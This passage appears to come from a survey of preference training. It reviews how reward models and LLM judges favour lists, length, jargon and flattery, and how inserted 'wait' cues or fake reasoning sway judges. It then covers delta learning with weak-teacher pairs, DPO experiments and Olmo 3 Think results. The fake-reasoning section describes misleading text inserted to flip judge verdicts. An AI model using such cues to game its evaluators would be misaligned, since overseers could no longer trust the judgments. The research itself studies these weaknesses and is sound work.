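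For each feature, the researchers collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and showed the same pairs to seven models: four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. The LLM judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

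The disagreement rates need some care. Suppose a model picks the altered version with probability $p$, people pick it with probability $q$, and the two choices are independent. They then disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

which is 0.5 whenever people are evenly split, whatever the model does. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the flattery pairs while choosing flattery at a similar rate, so much of that disagreement may only reflect divided human opinion. The results for jargon and vagueness are better evidence of bias, because there the models chose the altered version much more often than people did.

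All four reward models were trained on the same preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one response used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers concluded that reward models can turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

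Some of this exaggeration comes from turning scores into choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of $\log(0.544/0.456)$, or about 0.18. A reward model that has learned exactly this advantage will still rank the jargon version first every time when the two responses are otherwise equal. If a developer uses that model to label new pairs and records only the winner, a 54% preference in the original labels can become nearly 100% among responses that would otherwise tie.

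A training method described in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) would limit this effect. Mistral trained a family of small models with a variant of DPO whose loss weights each response by the reward model's estimate of its chance of winning, rather than treating one as the winner and the other as the loser. If the reward model gives one response a 54% chance, the pair pushes training almost as hard toward the other response as toward that one.

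Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the reward models by adding training pairs in which the original chosen answer beat a rejected answer rewritten to include the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by about four points each for structure and flattery. The original models had not overvalued those two features, so the extra pairs overcorrected them. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

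### "Wait" between two answers

The phrase "wait, let me think" is much more typical of a reasoning trace than bullet points and jargon, which are mostly features of finished answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, came to the phrase through a different problem: some judges favour an answer because of its position. They tested two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it) and three models that don't reason before they answer (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3).

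On the Emerton-DPO preference dataset, DeepSeek-R1 identified the better answer 85% of the time when that answer came second, but only 60% of the time when it came first. The researchers suspected that reasoning models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as a conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek judges then favored the later answer even more, an effect the researchers named superficial reflection bias.

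Their explanation is doubtful, though, because DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had the largest position effect on this dataset. It was right 93% of the time when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first. The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that produces this bias. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favored the first answer on the same dataset.

The phrase also wasn't part of either answer. The experiment suggests that a reflective phrase can make a judge favor the text that follows it. It doesn't show that a judge prefers a trace containing more such phrases, which is what would matter for a preference pair. The two could be related, though the experiment didn't test this. In a trace, "wait" usually comes just before a correction, so a judge that favors whatever follows "wait" might give the correction too much credit.

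#### Fake reasoning

A follow-up with the same lead author used more judges and more kinds of text. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested 17 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI families. They define fake reasoning bias as a tendency to favour the surface form of reasoning even when the logic is flawed, and they tested six kinds of insertion:

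| Inserted text | Where it went | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting words | Between the two options | "wait wait" |
| A remark about thinking | Between the two options | "Let me think." |
| A change of mind | Between the two options | "However, on the second thought." |
| Shallow reasoning | After both options | A claim that most experts favour the wrong option |
| Deep reasoning | After both options | A flawed argument in several steps |
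| Fake reflection | After both options | An account of first favouring the right option, then the wrong one |

The short cues lowered accuracy on preference data by 10% to 15% in the worst cases, and on factual questions typically by 2% to 9%. OpenAI's o1's accuracy on the preference data fell from 79% to 65%. Judges that didn't reason first kept their original verdicts about 10% more often than reasoning judges. Size and age also mattered. Larger Qwen2.5 models were steadier than smaller ones, and GPT-5, one of the newest judges tested, was among the steadiest.

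In the tests of short cues, the wrong option always came second. Accuracy would therefore fall if the cue drew judges toward the second option, but it would also fall if the cue confused them. Testing pairs with the right option second would separate the two explanations, because a pull toward the second option would then raise accuracy.

For the longer insertions, the researchers put the options in random order and always argued for the wrong one. Shallow reasoning did the most damage. On preference data, reasoning judges kept their original verdict only 40% of the time after reading it, compared with 60% after fake reflection. If the appearance of careful thought were what mainly persuaded judges, fake reflection should have done at least as much damage as a bare appeal to experts. The researchers suggest that the self-checks in the reflective text weakened its misleading message. Alternatively,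 judges may have mostly deferred to a stated verdict and given less weight to the reasoning around it.

The judges' traces give some idea of what went wrong, although the examples are few. In one case, a "wait" cue reduced the uncertain expressions in the judge's trace from four to one and added an expression of confidence, and the verdict changed from right to wrong. In other cases, judges copied phrases from the inserted argument into their own reasoning almost word for word.

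#### Attempts to correct the judges

In the follow-up, the researchers tried warning the judge about common fallacies and, separately, asking it to check its own reasoning for mistakes. On chemistry questions, these instructions raised accuracy by 6% to 10% when the prompt contained a short cue. On Truthy-DPO, a preference dataset, they mostly failed, and asking reasoning judges to do the self-check sometimes lowered their accuracy by 8%. This limits the instructions' usefulness, because developers most need a judge for open-ended comparisons like those in Truthy-DPO, whereas a program can check many chemistry answers against a key.

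The earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues tested three remedies against position bias, the bias most similar to the effect of the "wait" phrase, but did not try to correct that effect itself. The remedies were a warning, a request for self-reflection and a set of five worked examples. None changed average accuracy by more than five points, and the worked examples lowered it slightly. The same remedies worked much better against false claims that most people preferred the wrong answer, raising accuracy on Truthy-DPO by 10 to 27 points.

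### Judges that reason first

These studies make reasoning judges look like a poor choice for comparing traces. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used three small Qwen3 models, of up to 4 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Because the weights stay the same, this is a cleaner comparison than one between a reasoning model and a different, non-reasoning model.

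With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks. It also resisted irrelevant features better. The table gives its average consistency score under four conditions:

| Change to the comparison | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
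| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding the rejected response with extra words | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Padding remained the hardest test even with reasoning on. Reasoning also did little for a judge too weak for the task. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on difficult chat comparisons and on safety, with or without reasoning.

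The two sets of findings don't directly contradict each other, since Jayarao and colleagues did not test phrases that imitate reflection. Wang and colleagues did test them, on 17 judges, but the models they compared differ in more than whether they reason first. For example, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B, but the rate at which it kept its verdicts was nearly 15 points lower. That gap could come from the reasoning itself or from the distillation data.

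The first study by Wang and colleagues even gives some support to Jayarao and colleagues. A false claim about majority opinion reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy less than DeepSeek-V3's on all four preference datasets. On Emerton-DPO, R1 lost 36 points and V3 lost 45. So reasoning before a verdict probably protects a judge against padding and social pressure. A judge may be particularly vulnerable to text that resembles its own reasoning, but showing this would require a test that inserts "wait" cues and switches a single model's reasoning on and off.

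### Hedging

Judges' reactions to expressions of doubt are harder to predict. A hesitant trace might look careful to one judge and incompetent to another, and a phrase such as "wait, that may be wrong" is both a reconsideration and a hedge. If judges like reconsideration but dislike doubt, they have reason both to reward the phrase and to penalize it.

Two studies from 2024 suggest that raters penalise doubt. One of them, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to expressions of either certainty or uncertainty.

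A reward model trained on these datasets produced the same ranking with much larger gaps. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies built from phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a plain statement would be preferred to an uncertain one more than 99% of the time.

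The figures from the datasets don't show that the hedging caused the rejections. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged answers may simply have been worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) avoids this problem by adding the expressions to existing answers without changing their content. The judge's task was to decide whether each answer was correct, and it had a reference answer to compare with. These are the results for answers written by GPT-4:

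| Judge and type of answer | Plain | With certainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, correct answers accepted | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, incorrect answers rejected | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, correct answers accepted | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, incorrect answers rejected | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

The smaller judge treated hedging as a sign of error, so it rejected about half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, but it also caught more of the incorrect ones. The effect on the larger judge was only a few points, and newer, stronger judges may be affected even less. Even so, when the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to a stronger model's answers, judges switched to the weaker model's answer in more than 30% of cases.

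Human judges in that study based their verdicts on correctness and were not put off by the hedges. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that annotators dislike uncertainty, but the two groups had different tasks. People can ignore tone when marking an answer right or wrong, but they may reasonably prefer the reply that hedges less when choosing the better of two.

The instructions given to raters can also change whether they reward or penalise hedging. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, point out that the judges behind UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, rated responses partly on honesty, which the dataset defines to include expressing uncertainty about a problem. A judge that follows this definition should reward some of the hedges that other raters penalise.

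All of this concerns short replies. Expressing doubt in a final answer helps the user judge how far to trust it. In the middle of a reasoning trace, doubt can lead the model to check a step. A judge's dislike of doubt in final answers may not extend to traces. If it does, preference training could discourage the model from checking its steps as well as from expressing doubt.

### From a judge's taste to a model's habit

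There is some evidence that training changes how much models hedge. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one also trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The first two used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the third used more expressions of certainty. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way.

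This is consistent with raters penalizing doubt, but the evidence comes from comparing finished models. Llama 2's chat version had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so either could have caused the change. The researchers also didn't retrain a model on the same pairs with hedges balanced between the two responses, which would have isolated the effect of the raters' choices.

Zamaraeva and colleagues provide a useful counterexample, although they studied the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers. They first checked whether raters favour responses that contain the phrase, correcting for length. In two datasets rated by people, the phrase multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.37 and 1.24. In the data used to train the open model Tülu 3, where GPT-4o was the judge, it multiplied the odds by 1.09, which means that a response with the phrase wins about 52% of comparisons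 with otherwise equal responses. In UltraFeedback the figure was 0.99, or no effect.

In a test on 424 sentences from real papers, each of four open reward models scored the original sentence above a version that replaced the phrase with a neutral clause of the same length in 67% to 71% of cases. Three of the four scored the phrase even higher in recent papers where one human reader had marked it as annoying, but a second reader's labels showed no such difference.

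Tülu 3 showed no consistent rise in its use of the phrase after DPO, though a rise would be expected if preferences in the data reliably became habits. The researchers had its 8-billion-parameter version write papers from real titles and abstracts at each stage of training. With titles from 2019, it used the phrase 0.04 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.09 times after DPO and 0.04 times after reinforcement learning. With titles from 2026, the rates were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21. The counts are small, at 21 to 26 uses per stage.

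GPT-6-sol, a commercial model, used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words in the same kind of test, while human authors in 2019 used it about 0.1 times. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training caused this. They argue that such a contrast may look honest and careful in a single response, and that comparing two responses can't show how tiresome it becomes across a whole text. Testing this would require a model that has the habit and a known training history, and Tülu 3 doesn't have the habit.

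The result for Tülu 3 resembles what Ferrara and colleagues found for Markdown. Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, but its use hardly changed after DPO. A judge's preference for a marker is therefore weak evidence that training will make it more common. One possible reason is that a two-word phrase contributes only a few terms to the DPO sum, while a difference in length affects thousands.

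The judge may see only the answer, as in *Thinking LLMs*. The Mistral team also removed the traces before its reward model scored the responses, so any bias the model had toward a reasoning style could not directly affect the labels. None of these studies counted words such as "wait" in long traces before and after pairwise training, so it remains an assumption that judges' preferences lead models to use reflective phrases habitually.

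### Copying the style of a trace

Research on imitation covers long traces, but it tests supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected traces to offset the habits in the examples. It can show how readily a model acquires a style and whether the style helps, but not that pairwise comparison favors that style.

Models do seem to acquire the appearance of careful thought readily. The Mistral team added long reasoning traces to the fine-tuning data of its ordinary chat model. The more they added, the better the model did on science and mathematics benchmarks. But it also began to reflect, talk to itself and backtrack excessively, which the team considered unnatural in a general chat model. Because the gains and these habits appeared together, we can't tell from this experiment whether the model could have had one without the other.

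Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the appearance of careful thought from its substance in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long traces, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 40 points to 56.7%. Removing reasoning keywords from the traces made little difference, and using traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it substantially. Training traces may therefore work without words that signal reflection, but they need steps that follow from one another.

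In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) built artificial traces that copied the structure and vocabulary of successful ones. Models trained on these did about as well as models trained on real traces, and performance improved even when the artificial traces led to wrong answers. This supports the idea that models learn a good deal from surface patterns. It is also evidence that those patterns are useful, because learning them made the models more accurate.

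A pattern could help by giving the model occasions to check its work, even if the word that introduces the check is arbitrary. Li and colleagues removed keywords from the training data, which is different from preventing a trained model from writing "wait" when it is about to correct itself. To show that the word is unnecessary in a trained model, researchers would have to suppress it during reasoning and find that accuracy stays the same.

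## The view that comparison teaches better reasoning

Some researchers accept that paired responses differ in length and style but think a model learns mainly from the difference in quality. Their best evidence comes from cases where training a model to imitate the chosen responses makes it worse, while training it to prefer those same responses over even weaker ones makes it better. A model that merely copied its training text couldn't improve that way.

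### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They write $\mu(x,y)$ for the utility of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where utility can be any quantity a developer wants to increase. In a preference pair, the chosen response $y_w$ has higher utility than the rejected response $y_l$, so $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$. They hypothesize that for some natural pairs, preference training raises the model's utility above $\mu(x,y_w)$, even though $y_w$ is no better than what the model can already write and so fine-tuning on it has no effect or does harm.

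In a pilot experiment, researchers filtered the UltraFeedback preference data to remove every response written by a model that ranked close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. They then trained two Llama 3 models on the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model originally averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 56.1 after fine-tuning on the chosen responses and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8 originally, 54.0 after fine-tuning and 59.0 after DPO.

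### Three bold sections over two

In a fully controlled test, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of bold sections, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then counted the sections it wrote when a prompt asked for bold sections without giving a number.

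| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with nine sections | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with three | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

The model normally wrote more than three sections per response, and fine-tuning it on three-section responses lowered its count. Training it on pairs in which a three-section response was preferred to a two-section one raised the count almost fourteenfold. In one sample answer, the model went from 5 bold sections to 89, mostly by putting single words in bold. Reversing the preference labels nearly eliminated the sections, and pairs with equal counts had almost no effect, so the difference in counts within pairs caused the change.

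A simplified model helps to explain the size of the effect. Suppose training can adjust only one number, $a$, which makes responses with many sections more or less likely:

$$\pi_a(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a\,k(y)}}{Z(a)}$$

Here $k(y)$ is the number of sections in response $y$, and $Z(a)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The log-ratio of a response is $a\,k(y) - \log Z(a)$. Subtracting the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's leaves $a(3-2) = a$, so the DPO loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta a)$. This loss keeps falling as $a$ grows, however many sections the model already writes.

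Fine-tuning on three-section responses instead maximises $3a - \log Z(a)$. The slope of that expression is 3 minus the model's current average number of sections, so it reaches zero when the average is three. Fine-tuning therefore has a target, while DPO has only a direction. (The real results are less tidy, since fine-tuning on nine sections overshot to 24.6.)

The experiment is good evidence for delta learning, but it also shows that comparison can teach things other than quality. Bold type doesn't make an answer better, and the loss would look the same if $k$ counted correct steps, uses of "wait" or thousands of tokens. DPO trains the model toward whatever consistently distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and it can push the model far beyond anything in the data.

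Preference training doesn't always increase formatting this much. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO hardly changed the rate of Markdown, although their annotators favoured it. But in the bold-section pairs, the chosen response always had more sections, and little else distinguished it from the rejected one. In ordinary data, a feature matches the annotators' choice in only some of the pairs and competes with many other features. Once some mixture of features lets the model rank the pairs correctly, the updates shrink.

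### Weaker models as teachers

Geng and colleagues next tested differences in general ability. On 50,000 prompts, they paired answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers by a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. They then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers, so no chosen answer could be better than what it already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7 and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small but in the predicted order.

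The gains were larger with Tülu 3, an open chat model. Its developers had built their preference data with strong models and a GPT-4o judge, and the judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one and labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. They trained Tülu's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on these pairs and tested it on eleven benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

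| Pairs | Chosen model's own GSM8K score | GSM8K after training | Average after training | Mean length, chosen and rejected (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 76.0 | 57.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 | 777 and 1,318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 61.1 | 779 and 1,041 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.4 | 709 and 777 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 84.2 | 63.0 | 444 and 441 |

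The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote its chosen answers, is about as good as the starting model on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, the test of competition problems, where the starting model scores 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on that test therefore doesn't require learning beyond the teacher's level. The first row of pairs is better evidence of such learning, because the model that wrote its chosen answers was almost ten points worse than the student on GSM8K, yet the student gained nearly four points.

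The answer lengths also support the view that the model learned from differences in quality. In all three cheap datasets, the chosen answers were shorter on average, so the model can't have improved just by following a preference for longer text. But the averages may be misleading. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and a few such answers could raise the mean for rejected answers even if chosen answers were typically longer. When the researchers read pairs from their best dataset, they found some where only the chosen answer was correct, some where it gave more detail, and some where it worked through the problem while the rejected answer stated only a result. In the last two kinds, the chosen answer is usually longer.

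#### How large the gap should be

The researchers varied the gap by building 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's average after training rose with the difference in scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less, and improving them added little once they were about as good as the student's own.

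Two datasets made the student model worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model as rejected. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. The researchers suggest that this drop is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the student's, because training then discourages the good behaviour in both.

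Safety tests hint at what happens when the "better" model is worse in some respect. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than the 1.5B version, averaging 57.6 against 71.1. After Tülu was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers, its own score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues think it learned the safety gap along with the other differences between the two models. This can't be the full explanation, because Tülu's score also fell, to 82.0, after training on the Llama pairs, where the chosen model was the more resistant one. The training prompts may have contributed to both declines.

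#### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a student sorts random points with $d$ coordinates into two classes. Two teachers label each point, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. A vector $\theta$ describes each classifier, with $\theta^*$ for the perfect one. Accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and $\alpha$ stands for the cosine of that angle. On average, an update moves the student in the direction

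$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|} - \frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

where $\theta_w$ is the better teacher and $\theta_l$ the worse one. The part of $v$ that points toward $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_w - \alpha_l$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate of the two, even if the student is better than both.

The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes. Training helps the student, whose own cosine is $\alpha_0$, if

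$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_v\rangle$$

Here $u_0$ and $u_v$ are the parts of the student (scaled to length one) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The right-hand side is large only when the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's own, which is unlikely for random mistakes in many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

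In the same example, the useful part of $v$ has size 0.28 and the perpendicular part typically has length 1.25, so the student moves more than four times as far in directions unrelated to accuracy as it does toward the right answer. The proof treats those directions as random and shows that they rarely do harm if training stops in time. With two language models, some of those directions would correspond to consistent habits of format and phrasing, which a reader could notice in the trained model even if its accuracy improved.

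### Preference training in Olmo 3 Think

All of these experiments used ordinary answers of a few hundred tokens. Ettinger and colleagues applied the idea to long reasoning traces by pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B for Olmo 3 Think. Only about a fifth of the 200,000 prompts were mathematics or programming problems, and the rest included chat, science and safety requests.

They tested the recipe on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning, and compared it with further fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone:

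| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Olmo before | Fine-tuning on chosen traces | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
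| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The gain on AIME 2025 is far larger than chance variation between test runs. When the team repeated evaluations, scores on the similar AIME 2024 test had a standard deviation of about half a point.

The drop from fine-tuning is harder to explain, because Qwen3 32B beats the Olmo model on all ten benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen's traces were worse than those Olmo had already been trained on in the first round of fine-tuning. The result shows that training on comparisons can improve a model with traces it no longer benefits from imitating. It doesn't show that weak teachers can help a stronger student, since Qwen is the stronger model here.

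The gains also don't closely follow the ability gap. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the chosen model scored 25 points higher than the rejected one, yet Olmo's score fell 4.5 points. On MMLU the gap was 33 points, and Olmo's score fell slightly. If training simply moved a model from the weaker teacher's behaviour toward the stronger teacher's, these scores should have risen too.

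Reinforcement learning provides another test. If DPO had taught only a manner of writing, one might expect later training on checked answers to erase its advantage. The team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without DPO first:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
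| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, and its advantage mostly remained after reinforcement learning was added, though the size depended on the task. On the OMEGA mathematics problems, which reinforcement learning targeted directly, the models with and without DPO ended up about level. On AIME 2025, the model without DPO nearly caught up. These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

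Ettinger and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. A model can raise its single-attempt score just by giving its most common answer more reliably, but that wouldn't help it solve problems it had never solved in 32 attempts. After DPO, the model's output was less varied, yet its pass@k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems was higher for every $k$ up to 32. The team concluded that DPO had widened the range of problems the model could solve.

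That is probably the best evidence in the Olmo results that Olmo learned more than surface style, but it doesn't settle what Olmo learned. If the 0.6-billion-parameter model often loops or stops early, training against its traces could teach Olmo to finish more of its attempts, which would raise pass@k without its individual reasoning steps becoming sounder. Longer searches could have the same effect.

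The gap mattered again when the team built data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace. The team first tried to update an older recipe with a better judge and stronger models. The new data brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than the old, which the team attributed to a lack of contrast, since nearly all the answers were now good. Two changes then proved critical. The team made sure that weak models always contributed answers, and it used the worst answer as the rejected one.

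Ettinger and colleagues cite SmolLM3, which also had a preference stage, as a precedent for pairing traces from models of different ability.

### What the gap between two traces contains

A gap between two models is weak evidence of how their traces differ. Lee and colleagues tried to identify those differences, using mathematics problems for both training and the main tests. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, using 16,500 problems from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces.

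They began by comparing strong and weak data. Each strong pair contained a correct and an incorrect trace by DeepSeek-R1. The weak pairs preferred a trace by s1-7B to one by s1-3B, two small reasoning models, and nobody checked the answers. Fine-tuning on the chosen traces improved the model with the R1 data but made it worse with the s1-7B data. DPO improved the model by a similar amount with both datasets, so delta learning also seems to work for reasoning traces.

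Next they kept s1-3B as the rejected model and changed the chosen one. For each pairing, GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rated the traces on the five qualities, and the researchers averaged five ratings. The table gives the chosen model's lead over s1-3B:

| Chosen model | Each step follows from the last | Use of given facts | Arithmetic | Overall plan | Share of useful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
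| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

Using a stronger model to generate the chosen traces made little difference to the student's mathematics scores, perhaps because the student was already good at mathematics. But its scores on science and programming tests rose steadily, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to the wider gap in reasoning quality between the chosen and rejected traces.

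The table doesn't establish that explanation, because all five ratings tend to rise together as the chosen model improves. Anything else that changes with the chosen model, such as its vocabulary, layout or trace length, could explain the student's scores equally well. The ratings also come from an LLM judge, and such judges can give high ratings to reasoning that only looks careful. In one exception to the pattern, Nemotron-4B scored higher than s1-14B on the four measures of logic but had a smaller share of useful text, so wordiness depends partly on the model family.

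### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

In *Decomposing the Delta*, preference training raised the mathematics score with all four combinations of right and wrong answers, even when the preferred trace was wrong and the rejected one was right. The gain ranged from 0.8 points when both traces were wrong to 1.9 when only the preferred trace was right. Every trace came from Nemotron-4B, and all four sets covered the same 3,500 problems.

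Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer. Something besides correctness must contribute, but it could be length or how often the model changes course, since right and wrong traces from one model may also differ in these ways. They did not separate these differences from quality.

There is also a problem with symmetry. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is

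$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

Swapping the labels in each pair reverses the direction of the training update. If a small step in one direction makes the model more accurate, a small step in the opposite direction should make it less accurate, whether the pairs differ in logic, style or length. So if the wrong-over-right set contained the same traces as the right-over-wrong set, no single difference between right and wrong traces could easily explain why both sets improved accuracy.

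Geng and colleagues saw the expected pattern when they reversed labels. Training the model to prefer two bold sections over three reduced the number of sections, and training it to prefer a weaker model's answers lowered the average score. Pairs with three sections on both sides had almost no effect, as the formula also predicts when the two sides don't differ consistently. Right-over-right pairs should behave similarly unless the researchers had a rule for choosing which correct trace to prefer.

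The gain that all four sets share may therefore come from something that doesn't depend on the labels. One possibility is that DPO helped by moving the student away from the habits of the smaller model that wrote both responses, since DPO often lowers the probability of both during training. Results on science questions slightly support this. The two sets that rejected wrong answers scored 57.3% and 57.1%, against 56.7% and 56.6% for the two that rejected right ones, so the rejected responses may have mattered more than the chosen ones.

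The choice of checkpoint could also explain the shared gain. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint of each model from shortly before training converged. If they judged performance on the same benchmarks, even random changes to the model would tend to look like small gains over the base model, which was scored only once. A shared gain of 0.8 points is small enough for this to matter. The 1.1-point spread between the best and worst sets is a fairer guide to how much the labels contributed, and it is also small.

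### Selecting pairs by step coherence

In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues asked which of the five qualities best identifies useful pairs. They ranked the 16,500 pairs of traces from s1-32B and s1-3B by the size of the gap in each quality, then trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

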